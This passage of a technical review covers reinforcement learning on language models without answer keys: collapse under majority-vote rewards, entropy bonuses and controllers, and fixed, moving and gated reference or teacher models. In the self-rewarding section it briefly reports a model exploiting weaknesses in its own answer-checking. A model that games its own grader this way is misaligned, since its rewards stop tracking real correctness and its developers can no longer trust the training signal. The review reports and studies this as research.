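Differences between models also fit the theory. In experiments by He and colleagues, base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner, with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failing by step 40. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest running a model to collapse to test how well it would respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. The test needs no answer key and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the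 full training runs.

### Testing the theory in a small network

Ding tested the mechanism in 924 training runs of a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The network read six digits and judged whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Brief training with labels raised its accuracy to between 82% and 92%, and majority votes then replaced the labels. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. In the runs that collapsed, accuracy fell to 50% because the network gave every input the same answer.

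A modified version ran the network on the digits twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, so any change that favoured + on every input cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable bias to the output, and when this bias was strong, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Together these results are the best evidence for the theory, because they show what happens when the proposed cause is removed and then put back.

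The numerical predictions did less well. Ding measured the coupling in each starting network and simulated its training without fitting anything to the outcomes. On average, the simulations predicted collapse in 46% of runs, but 71% collapsed. They ranked the risks well, giving a collapsing run a higher risk than a stable one about 87% of the time. When used to make a yes-or-no forecast for each combination of network and training-set size, they were right in 71% of cases, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. One confident network that should have been almost immune collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

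Measurements of a starting model can identify high-risk runs but can't show that a run is safe. One reason is that the coupling changes as the network learns. In one case, the protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 (relative to the problem-specific part of learning) within one pass through the data. Another reason is that networks have more than one shared direction. Even when a bonus for variety across each batch kept the two answers balanced, the network settled on an arbitrary rule, and its accuracy fell to chance.

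### Models that grade their own answers

A self-rewarding model writes responses and then grades them. This can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. tried it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression, and a second prompt asked it whether the expression was correct. Around step 200, the grades became less accurate as the model exploited weaknesses in its own checking. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50% while the number of solved puzzles kept rising.

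He and colleagues class this as an external reward because it relies on arithmetic being easy to check. But the same model does the checking, and the result depends on how well it follows the instructions. The base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. An instruction-trained version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding. They analyse a confidence reward, the log-probability that the model gives its own response, rather than a written judgement. In each round the model samples n pairs of responses and trains on the difference in reward within each pair, with a penalty for moving away from the previous model.

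The guarantee limits how often the final model gives its own likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors, this share of prompts is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one. κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely response, so a less confident model has a larger κ₀. The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero and that the available models include the best solution to each round's objective.

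Fu and colleagues emphasize the last term, which contains the starting model's weakness and shrinks exponentially with more rounds. But they define c to cover the starting model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the last term is never larger than the one before it. Extra rounds can therefore cut the bound by at most half. Long responses also make c tiny. If the most likely response to some prompt has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, 1/√c is at least 190, and the bound is informative only if n is well above 38,000.

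More importantly, the guarantee shows that the model comes to strongly favour one response, as the sharpening theorem does for a majority vote, but that response doesn't have to be correct. Fu and colleagues describe this as "internal consistency" and a safeguard against collapse. This consistency keeps the model from becoming indecisive, but a model that confidently answered 0 to every question would also meet the standard.

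### Taking the vote somewhere else

Zhang and colleagues designed Co-rewarding to make a shared error harder to reward. In one variant, the model answers both the original question and a version rephrased by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. In a second, the labels come from votes by a teacher whose parameters are a moving average of the student's. Each update gives the student's current parameters a weight of about 1% at first and about 0.01% by the end. A combined variant uses the teacher's answers to rephrased questions.

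The rephrasing variant stayed stable on MATH, a set of 7,500 problems, but collapsed on DAPO-14k, which has about 14,100. The teacher variant stayed stable on both. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved after each kind of training. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and AIME 2024 is much harder.

| Source of labels | GSM8K, trained on MATH | GSM8K, trained on DAPO-14k | AIME 2024, trained on DAPO-14k |
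|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.2 | 26.2 | 4.6 |
| True answers | 89.8 | 85.1 | 20.6 |
| Majority vote | 90.1 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Rephrased questions | 91.3 | 75.9 | 10.6 |
| Moving-average teacher | 88.9 | 91.9 | 14.3 |
| Both | 90.8 | 90.5 | 15.1 |

When models were trained on MATH, rewarding them by a plain vote worked about as well on GSM8K as any other method. The methods differed more when models were trained on DAPO-14k. There, the teacher variant beat training with the true answers on the easy test, but training with the true answers did clearly better on the hard test.

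Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. Another possible reason, based on Ding's theory, is that a habit of answering 0 would affect a rephrased question as much as the original, so the two votes would still agree. A slow teacher picks up such a habit only after a delay, and until then its labels penalize the student for it.

The teacher still has to learn, though. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, the accuracy of its labels barely changed, whereas the labels from a teacher that kept updating improved throughout training. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k, freezing the teacher lowered the GSM8K score from 94.0% to 88.4%.

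The published training curves cover only about 300 steps, while the best-tuned majority vote in the experiments by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000, so it is unclear whether a moving teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that refined voting methods can reduce the tendency to confirm existing errors, but that the reward still comes from the model's own answers. If a wrong answer dominates both the student's and the teacher's votes, nothing in the loop can correct it.

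## Exploration bonuses and entropy control

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model tries, even when the training program checks every answer against an answer key. A model can only learn from answers it still tries, so developers add terms to the reward or the loss to encourage exploration, which means trying different answers.

### Why entropy falls when the rewards are right

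The usual explanation comes from Cui and colleagues (2025). In the simplest kind of update, training changes the logit of each answer (its log-probability, up to a shared constant) by a small step η times its advantage A. Entropy then changes by about

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

The covariance is positive when the model's more likely answers earn higher rewards. If the model gives 42, 40 and 38 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 42 is right, then 42 has an advantage of +0.4 and the other answers have −0.6 (before any division by the standard deviation). The covariance is 0.23, so entropy falls. If 40 is right, the covariance is −0.09 and entropy rises, but only until 40 becomes likely enough to make the covariance positive. Entropy therefore falls first on the questions a model already tends to get right, and later on the others if training succeeds.

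Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trace most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO on about 17,000 problems with known answers. Entropy dropped quickly, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose sharply and then levelled off. When they added an entropy bonus that held entropy near its starting value, accuracy kept rising and ended higher, so accuracy could improve without the loss of entropy.

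Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, offers a reason for the levelling off. The gradient that drives learning is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy has almost stopped learning, even if its answers are wrong.

Entropy still predicts performance poorly. Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations between entropy and average accuracy on most of their tests, and on a coding test accuracy was higher when entropy was lower. Lower entropy was more clearly linked to overconfidence. Training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them, and this was worse in runs where entropy fell further.

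### Clipping, reused samples and narrow data

GRPO usually limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Once the ratio of new to old probability goes above 1.2 or below 0.8, moving further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. A token with probability 0.01 can thus rise to roughly 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, so the upper limit mostly restricts rare tokens. When Jin and colleagues raised it to 1.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing. Reducing the lower limit to 0.72 let rare tokens lose more probability and caused the worst collapse, while raising it to 0.88 made the collapse milder.

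Trainers often split a batch into parts and update the model after each part, so the later updates are off-policy, meaning they use responses from a slightly older policy. Making two or four updates per batch instead of one made entropy fall faster under the standard limits and rise faster with the upper limit at 1.28. The extra updates also raised rewards on the training problems but improved average accuracy on the maths tests by less than 1%.

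Less varied training data led to lower entropy. Sets of similar problems gave lower entropy than random sets of the same size in all but one comparison, and smaller sets gave lower entropy than larger ones. A small set probably lowers entropy by letting the model become certain about a few answers. Small sets were the safe ones in the majority-vote experiments because the failure there was a shared wrong habit, which has more time to spread when the set is large.

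### How strong a bonus has to be

The obvious countermeasure is to add a multiple of the entropy to the reward. This works well in robotics and games, but Shen found that it does little for language models. Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, but nearly all tokens would be useless at any given point in a response. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. Shen therefore counts only the entropy among the most likely tokens.

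Developers usually find the right strength for the exploration term by trial and error, even when there are only a few possible answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates it for a single question with n possible answers. If the strength c is below a lower boundary, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable, and if it is above an upper boundary, only spread-out policies are. Between the two boundaries, both kinds are stable, and the starting policy determines which kind results.

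In their simplest case, the reward for answer i is pᵢ, the probability that another sample agrees with it, and the exploration term pulls the policy toward uniform, where every answer has probability 1/n. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

pᵢ (pᵢ − S) + c (1/n − pᵢ)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the average reward. Suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Then M − S equals (1 − M)(nM − 1)/(n − 1), and the two terms cancel for the leading answer when

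c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

The leader gains if c is below this value and loses if c is above it. The value approaches the lower boundary, 1/n, as M approaches 1/n, and peaks at the upper boundary, n/(4(n − 1)), when M = 1/2. Hwang and Hwang prove that the same two boundaries hold when the other answers are unequal.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278. The table shows how strong the pull must be to stop a leading answer from taking over.

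| Leader's starting share | just over 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c must exceed | 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.278 |

With c = 0.2, the two terms balance when the leading answer's share is 23.5% or 76.5%. A leader that starts with 20% falls back until all ten answers have 10% each, but one that starts with 30% climbs to 76.5% and stays there. Preventing this climb takes the least strength early, because an answer with a small share rarely matches another sample and so earns little from agreement. Once the answer has half the probability, stopping it takes nearly three times as much.

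Hwang and Hwang tested this on a small language model that answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. With groups of 16 samples, the predicted boundaries shrink to 0.0875 and 0.243. When they started from a collapsed model and slowly raised c, it spread out again between 0.240 and 0.243 in four runs. When they started from a spread-out model and lowered c, it collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119, before c reached the predicted 0.0875, perhaps because of sampling noise.

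These numbers don't apply to other rewards. For a majority-vote reward with the same group size, the boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766. Raising the sampling temperature is no substitute, since in this theory it changes only the speed of collapse. In one simulation, raising it from 1 to 2 cut the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100.

### Before or after the normalization

The drawback of pulling a policy toward uniform is that a fully uniform policy only guesses. A bonus for rare answers can be gentler. Each sample gets a bonus of −b log(N/G), where b is a coefficient, G is the number of samples in the group, and N is the number of those with the same answer. When b is just above the value needed to stop the leading answer from taking all the probability, that answer keeps its lead.

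That strength depends on where the bonus enters the calculation. Suppose seven of eight samples answer 42 and one answers 40. The majority-vote reward is 1 higher for 42, while the bonus is higher for 40 by b(log 8 − log(8/7)), or b log 7. If the training program adds the bonus to the reward, 40 gets the higher total when b exceeds 1/log 7, or about 0.514. For G samples with a single dissenting answer, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

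GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the total already includes the bonus, the division scales the vote rewards and the bonus equally, and 40 stays ahead. But if the program adds the bonus after the division, only the vote rewards are scaled. Their standard deviation is 0.33, so the lead of 1 becomes a lead of 3.02, and b has to exceed 1.55.

That is the strength needed to rescue a policy that has almost collapsed. Keeping a spread-out policy from collapsing takes less, about 1.375 for free-form answers, or 2.7 times the threshold before the division. For groups of 8 to 64, that ratio is between 2.3 and 3.2. Rescue gets much harder as groups grow, and takes eight times the strength with 64 samples. In the letter experiment with groups of 64, Hwang and Hwang added a bonus of 0.974 after the division, and models stayed spread out or collapsed depending on how they began.

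### What the bonus saved on MATH-500

The most realistic test used a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and 128 problems from MATH-500, a standard test set. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on about half of them. The model trained for 200 steps on majority votes among eight samples. Without a bonus, at least 95% of the samples then gave the same answer on 66% to 79% of the problems that had not started out nearly unanimous. A bonus of 0.6 cut that share of problems to 2% or less when they added it before the division, but made almost no difference when they added it after.

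The table gives average results in per cent. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share of problems where at least one of 32 attempts is right. In the last row, a separate model chose the best of 32 attempts.

| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus before division | Bonus after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| Pass@32 | 81.6 | 56.1 | 71.0 | 57.2 |
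| Majority of 32 | 53.7 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| Best of 32 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 52.8 |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. A developer who can check 32 attempts benefits from the variety, while a user who sees one answer is better off without the bonus.

On these problems, though, the untrained model did best whenever there was a way to choose among its attempts. The bonus limited the damage from training on votes, but there is little sign that the training itself helped. This may be partly because the problems were chosen to be hard for a majority vote. Stronger bonuses gave worse results. With a bonus of 0.8, pass@1 fell to 24.3% in two runs, and in a third the model mostly stopped giving answers in the required format.

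### Why variety can't correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang also prove that a bonus of this kind cannot change which answer is most probable. Suppose 40 is correct but 42 is more probable. Probabilities change continuously in their model, so 40 could overtake 42 only after the two became equally probable. A rule that treats all answers alike would then change both probabilities equally, so they would stay equal. The equations also determine earlier probabilities from later ones, so the two would have to have been equal from the start. Because 42 started with a higher probability, 40 can never overtake it.

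The proof covers any reward and exploration term that depend only on how common each answer is. These include majority votes, entropy bonuses, bonuses for rare answers and a pull toward the uniform distribution. The proof holds with or without GRPO's division. Exploration can affect whether the model commits to an answer and how firmly, but not which answer.

Real training can break the rule, because the proof describes average changes on one question. Hwang, Park and colleagues showed that sampling noise can let a runner-up overtake the most common answer, and updates on other questions can also reorder the answers. Neither effect favours correct answers. On MATH-500, runs with the bonus corrected 14.7% of wrong majorities, compared with 9.9% without it, but they also lost 16.6% of right majorities, compared with 14.7% without it. Correcting wrong majorities reliably requires a signal that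 distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Steering entropy toward a target

A fixed bonus can also fail because conditions change during training. In one of Shen's runs, entropy held steady for about 200 steps and then swung widely. Shen therefore raises the bonus when entropy drops below a chosen band and lowers it when entropy rises above the band.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, borrow a standard tool from engineering, the proportional-integral controller. At each step t, it compares the measured entropy Hₜ with a target H* and calculates

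αₜ = Kₚ (Hₜ − H*) + Kᵢ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ (Hₖ − H*)

The first term responds to the current error and the second to the sum of all earlier errors. Training then multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by 1 + α and the loss on those with negative advantages by 1 − α. Reinforcing good samples tends to lower entropy and suppressing bad ones tends to raise it, so the weights push entropy back toward the target whether it is too high or too low.

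Suppose the target is 0.3 and entropy has been at 0.2 for eleven steps, with illustrative settings of Kₚ = 1 and Kᵢ = 0.1. The current error contributes −0.1 and the ten earlier errors contribute another −0.1, so α is −0.2. Positive tokens then get a weight of 0.8 and negative tokens a weight of 1.2. In the final version of the method, Yang and colleagues adjust only the tokens the model already considers very likely, for instance those with a probability above 95%. These tokens affect entropy more than rare tokens do, and leaving the rare ones unadjusted disturbs training less.

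They prove that the first term is enough when every update uses fresh samples, but that off-policy updates leave a lasting error unless the controller also has the second. A small extension of the earlier two-line model shows why. Let e be the entropy error, E its running total, g its growth rate and d a steady downward push:

e′ = g e − d − Kₚ e − Kᵢ E

E′ = e

Without the running total, the error settles at −d/(Kₚ − g). With g = 0.1, Kₚ = 0.3 and d = 0.02, entropy stays 0.1 below its target indefinitely. With the running total, the correction keeps building until the error is zero. The loop is stable if Kₚ > g and Kᵢ > 0, so the immediate term must still outweigh the growth. A large Kᵢ causes overshoot, which happens above 0.01 in this example.

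Similarly, the adaptive bonus that Jin and colleagues used grows by a fixed amount at every step where entropy is too low. In their run, entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around its target.

Yang and colleagues report that their controller held entropy near its target during training on more than a million prompts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it also scored higher overall on maths tests than QuestA and JustRL, two models built from the same base. Those models used different training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy control. All of this training used true answers. In a majority-vote loop, the same controller could hold entropy on target while the model's leading answers were wrong.

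### Balancing answers across a batch

The bonuses so far act on one question or one response at a time. Ding tried a bonus meant to counter the shared habits that make a model give every problem the same answer. With two possible answers, + and −, the bonus is β times the entropy of the batch's average answer. It has no effect when half the answers in a batch are +, so each problem can still settle firmly on its own answer, but it counteracts a shared habit that shifts them all toward +.

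The bonus stops such a shift from growing when

β > F′(a) / (4 [p(1 − p)]²)

where F′(a) is the slope of the vote's average push and p is the probability of the preferred answer. The requirement is greatest at an even split, where F′ is 1/8 and p(1 − p) is 1/4, which gives β = 1/2. In Ding's simulations, no run with β at 0.5 or more collapsed, even with 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed where separate sharpening of each problem would have left it. A weaker bonus of 0.25 protected runs with 512 problems but not those with 8,192.

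In the small Transformer that compared sums of digits, seven of eight runs without a bonus ended with nearly all answers the same, and none of the 24 runs with β at 0.5 or more did. But these 24 were the balanced networks mentioned earlier, which settled on an arbitrary rule.

Ding explains this by measuring how strongly training moves many answers together in different patterns. In the starting network, the pattern that shifts every answer the same way had a strength of about 14,500. The next strongest, which moves some answers toward + and others toward −, had a strength of about 5,100, and several more were above 2,000. A step on one problem moved that problem's own answer with a strength of only 94. Once the bonus had damped the first pattern, the second was still strong enough to take over. Because the second pattern kept the batch balanced, the bonus had no imbalance to correct. Ding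 concludes that a complete remedy would have to damp every strong pattern that doesn't match the model's current answers. Even that would only protect the model's existing answers, including the wrong ones.

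## Fixed, moving and gated reference models

A KL penalty pulls a policy toward the reference model's distribution, whereas an entropy bonus spreads the policy out regardless of how the model previously answered. How well the penalty works depends largely on whether the reference stays fixed during training.

### What a fixed reference allows

Let π(y) be the probability the policy gives to answer y, π₀(y) the probability the reference gives it, and r(y) its reward. The trainer maximizes

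Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the answer 42 has a probability of 0.40 under the reference and wins the vote. With β = 1, its weight rises to 0.40 × 2.718, or 1.09, while the other answers keep a combined weight of 0.60. Its new probability is 1.09/1.69, or 0.64. If the reference stays fixed, further training on the same vote won't raise the probability any more, because at 0.64 the penalty balances the reward.

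If the trainer instead resets the reference after every round, the gains compound as before, and the probability of 42 rises to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and approaches 1. Each round adds 1/β to the log-odds of 42, so ten rounds with resets produce the same policy as one round against a fixed reference with one-tenth the penalty.

The difference matters most when the majority is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 40 and its probability starts at 0.30. With a fixed reference, that probability falls to 0.18, and ten samples still include 40 86% of the time. After three rounds with resets, it falls to 0.035, and ten samples include 40 only 30% of the time. But the fixed reference limits the model's shift just as tightly when the majority answer, 42, is right, because the penalty contains no information about which answer is correct.

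A useful cap also needs a strong penalty. β has to be at least 0.38 to keep an answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 from ever passing 0.90. *M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.005 when training on majority votes, which by the formula would multiply the odds of the winning answer by e^200. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but a penalty this weak sets no practical limit. This may help explain why He and colleagues saw collapse under nearly every KL penalty they tried.

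### A reference that follows the model

Developers move the reference because a fixed one also holds back improvement. A small change to the earlier linear model of delayed correction shows the cost. Let x be the learner's deviation and m the reference's. The penalty pulls the learner toward the reference with strength k, and the reference follows the learner at a rate e (here a small number, not 2.718):

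x′ = g x − k(x − m)

m′ = e(x − m)

With a fixed reference, m and e are zero, and deviations die out if k is greater than g. With a moving one, a solution that grows or shrinks at rate λ has to satisfy

λ² + (k + e − g)λ − g e = 0

The last term, −g e, is the determinant of the system, which equals the product of the two roots. This product is negative whenever g and e are positive, so one root is positive however large k is. A reference that follows the learner can therefore slow divergence but can't remove it.

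With g = 0.1, k = 0.3 and e = 0.01, the positive root is 0.0047, so a deviation doubles about every 149 steps, compared with every 7 steps without a reference. The reference's deviation soon reaches 68% of the learner's, and the gap between them is too small for the pull to cancel the growth. With e = 0.001, doubling takes about 1,400 steps. A deviation would then grow by only 16% in a 300-step run, which a developer could easily mistake for stability.

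Some trainers periodically copy the learner into the reference and keep the reference frozen between copies. After each copy, the learner's deviation grows until the pull toward the reference balances the growth, at k/(k − g), or 1.5, times the copied value. Copying every 50 steps therefore doubles a deviation about every 85 steps. This repeated growth depends on the number of copies, though, and the deviation levels off once copying stops.

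### Teachers with extra information

In self-distillation, the reference model is also a teacher, because its prompt contains information the student's prompt lacks, such as a worked example or a correct solution. The teacher corrects the student's own responses token by token.

Shenfeld and colleagues connect this to the KL-regularized optimum. They assume that the model with an example in its prompt is roughly the policy that one round of optimization would produce. Solving the formula for the reward then gives, up to a scale and a constant,

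r(y) = log π(y | example) − log π(y)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the student gives it 0.25, the token earns a reward of +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.20, the reward is −1.39. This requires no hand-written reward function, but the quality of the implied reward depends on how well the teacher uses the example.

Extra information also changes the stability condition. Suppose it removes a share s of the deviation the teacher's weights have inherited from the student, so that the pull is toward (1 − s)m. The determinant becomes e(ks − g), and the loop is stable if s > g/k. With the numbers above, the information has to remove more than a third of the inherited deviation. If it removes less, the deviation still grows, but more slowly.

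*Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a teacher that was given weak information. The teacher had no answer key. Its prompt contained other questions with the model's own answers, and each update moved its weights only 0.5% of the way to the student's. On the 20% of questions where this material changed the teacher's answers most, it corrected Qwen3-4B's answer 36% of the time and made a correct answer wrong 23% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 26% and 27%. Llama's overall accuracy was up 1.0 percentage point after 250 updates but declined after 500, so updating the teacher slowly did not make up for unreliable information.

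### The case for a moving average

Shenfeld and colleagues tested three teachers. Training diverged when the teacher had the student's current weights. A frozen copy of the starting model gave stable training but a weaker student, because the teacher did not reflect what the student had learned. The best teacher was a moving average that took in between 1% and 5% of the student's weights at each step. Training on a new skill lasted one or two passes through the data.

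With that teacher, accuracy on a tool-use test rose from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The average score on six general tests barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 56.0%. However, the student picked up some of the teacher's habits, sometimes beginning a response with "Based on the text..." when its prompt contained no text.

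Results in *It Takes Two* (2026) also favour a moving average. The paper trains assistants to use the private details that a task requires and withhold the rest. The teachers' prompts contain the model's own explanations of why each detail is or isn't appropriate to disclose. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 55.3% of responses met both requirements with a moving average, compared with 47.1% without it.

### Lost doubts in mathematics

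*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. In mathematics, a fixed teacher did better than a moving-average teacher with a 5% rate, although training with either left the paper's main model worse than before.

They trace the losses to how a model writes when its prompt contains the solution. They counted how often ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", appeared in responses to 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between an eighth and half of the time.

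| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens per response | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in the prompt | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution in its prompt, the teacher gives little probability to words of doubt, so training discourages them in the student. At "Hmm", the divergence between student and teacher was up to 6.8 times the average. But during a test the student has no solution in its prompt, and it catches mistakes by expressing doubt. After training with a fixed teacher and full solutions, the model's score on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while training with GRPO on the same problems raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%. On one AIME problem about filling a grid with digits, the GRPO-trained model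 kept rechecking the constraints and reached the right answer, 45. The self-distilled model left out a constraint and answered 1,000.

Shorter responses and fewer expressions of doubt could both be side effects of some other damage, so Kim and colleagues tested whether suppressing doubt itself hurts performance. They ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words expressing doubt, even in correct responses. Performance fell, though by less than under self-distillation, so suppressing doubt accounts for at least part of the loss. The rest may come from losing expressions of doubt outside the list, or from something else. Asking the teacher to include more uncertainty raised the teacher's count of these words from 8.8 to 31.4, but the student still got much worse.

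A moving teacher makes this bias accumulate. Suppose no deviation grows on its own (g = 0), but the solution always raises the teacher's confidence by an amount b. With a fixed teacher, the student's confidence rises by b and stops. A moving teacher takes on the student's new confidence, and the solution adds b again. With k = 0.3 and e = 0.05, the student's confidence has risen by about 5b after 100 steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same kind of feedback causes the larger losses with a moving average. If b is an improvement in skill, however, developers want it to accumulate.

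They also suggest why self-distillation had worked well in chemistry. In earlier work, the chemistry training and test questions came from the same six main types. Doubt probably helps a model little once it has learned the few types of problem it will face. In mathematics, the model trained on about 14,000 different problems and was then tested on unfamiliar ones. When they cut the maths training set to 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even on the training score. On unfamiliar problems, the smallest training sets hurt performance most.

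### Refreshing the teacher only after progress

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's schedule while keeping the task and the extra information the same. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions, with four responses per question. Where possible, the teacher's prompt included another of the four responses, one that had reached the right answer. The scores below are average accuracies on 210 test questions, and the 100-step and 300-step results come from separate runs.

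| Teacher | After 100 steps | Best in 300 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from student every 2 steps | 0.225 | | |
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.000 |
| Moving average, rate 4% | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Fixed from the start | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| Copied at steps 50 and 100, then fixed | | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Copied only after progress | | 0.809 | 0.806 |

The researchers chose the 4% rate so that the moving average would have the same average age as a teacher copied every 50 steps. The copied teacher was ahead at step 100, and they conclude that freezing the teacher completely between updates helps in a way that age alone doesn't. The linear model supports this conclusion, at least with the numbers used above, since a deviation doubles in about 85 steps with the copied teacher and in 44 with the moving average.

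But a copy also transfers any temporary disturbance in full, whereas this moving average takes in 4% of it per step. The longer run with copies every 50 steps scored 0.744 at step 187 and zero at step 189, when the model was producing repetitive text. Guo and colleagues blame the copy at step 150, which they made while the student's entropy was unusually high. The run that kept the step-100 teacher did not collapse, which supports their explanation because it left out the later copies. The collapse also occurred in all three runs on chemistry and all three on biology, at steps ranging from 120 to 230. This schedule would have ranked first in a test that ended at step 100.

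Their alternative copies the student only if three conditions hold:

- At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
- The average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last copy.
- The longest recent response is less than 3.2 times the average length.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, used a similar rule, adopting a new network only after it beat the old one. In the chemistry run, the conditions for a copy held at steps 45, 85 and 130. The student never reached the reward of 0.894 required for the next copy, so the teacher stayed fixed for the last 170 steps. During those steps, the test score rose from 0.752 to 0.806. Rewards can't exceed 1, so this rule allows at most about 20 copies in a run of any length. In the linear model, that limit keeps a deviation from growing forever.

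The reward condition mattered most. Without it, the program made six copies and the score fell to zero at step 218. Without the 30-step minimum, it made 12 copies and ended at 0.731, and without the length condition, it made four copies and ended at 0.771.

On other tasks, the gated teacher prevented collapse, but its score still fell from a best of 0.573 to 0.485 on biology and from 0.643 to 0.536 on tool use. It finished ahead of the moving-average teacher on both, though its lead on the 50-question biology test was less than one question. The reward in these experiments comes from an answer key. In a majority-vote loop, the reward rises as the model's answers agree more with each other, so the same gating rule could let through a copy of a model that was getting worse.

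### Do task and horizon explain the disagreement?

Training length and the choice of which checkpoint to report explain part of it. In the 300-step chemistry runs, the moving average peaked much higher than the fixed teacher, at 0.798 against 0.738, but finished slightly behind. The final gap amounts to two or three test questions and could be chance. The fall from the peak is more reliable because it appeared on average across three runs. Shenfeld and colleagues, who used questions from the same chemistry collection, report the checkpoint with the best validation score, and *It Takes Two* also selects the best checkpoint. Results reported this way include a moving teacher's peak but leave out any later decline.

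Step counts are a poor measure of training length, however, because the number of questions per step varies. The 300-step chemistry runs used 16 questions per step, or 4,800 in total. Kim and colleagues used 256 per step, or 25,600 in their first 100 steps.

The better choice of teacher also depends on the task, though not simply on whether the task is mathematical. *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) compared a fixed teacher with a 5% moving average on three recommendation datasets. The fixed teacher scored 2% to 7% higher on all three.

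The effect of the teacher's extra information on the student's habits may matter more than the subject. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical questions, using examples that contained no written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and responses became only 9% shorter, even with a moving teacher. By contrast, responses shrank to a seventh of their length when the full maths solutions were in the prompt.

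The direction of drift also differs between tasks. In the chemistry runs with a moving average, entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0, while self-distillation on maths lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's entropy from 0.38 to 0.25. A moving teacher seems to let whatever drift the task produces continue, so a developer can't guard against it by watching only for overconfidence.

None of these studies varied the task, the information and the schedule together. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, lists as an open problem the comparison of fixed, moving and gated teachers that have the same extra information. The chemistry experiments partly make this comparison, but with only one model. The review also notes that developers can reduce the teacher's information over time as well as update its weights. Reducing the information might suit mathematics, where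 less complete solutions suppressed less doubt and did less damage.

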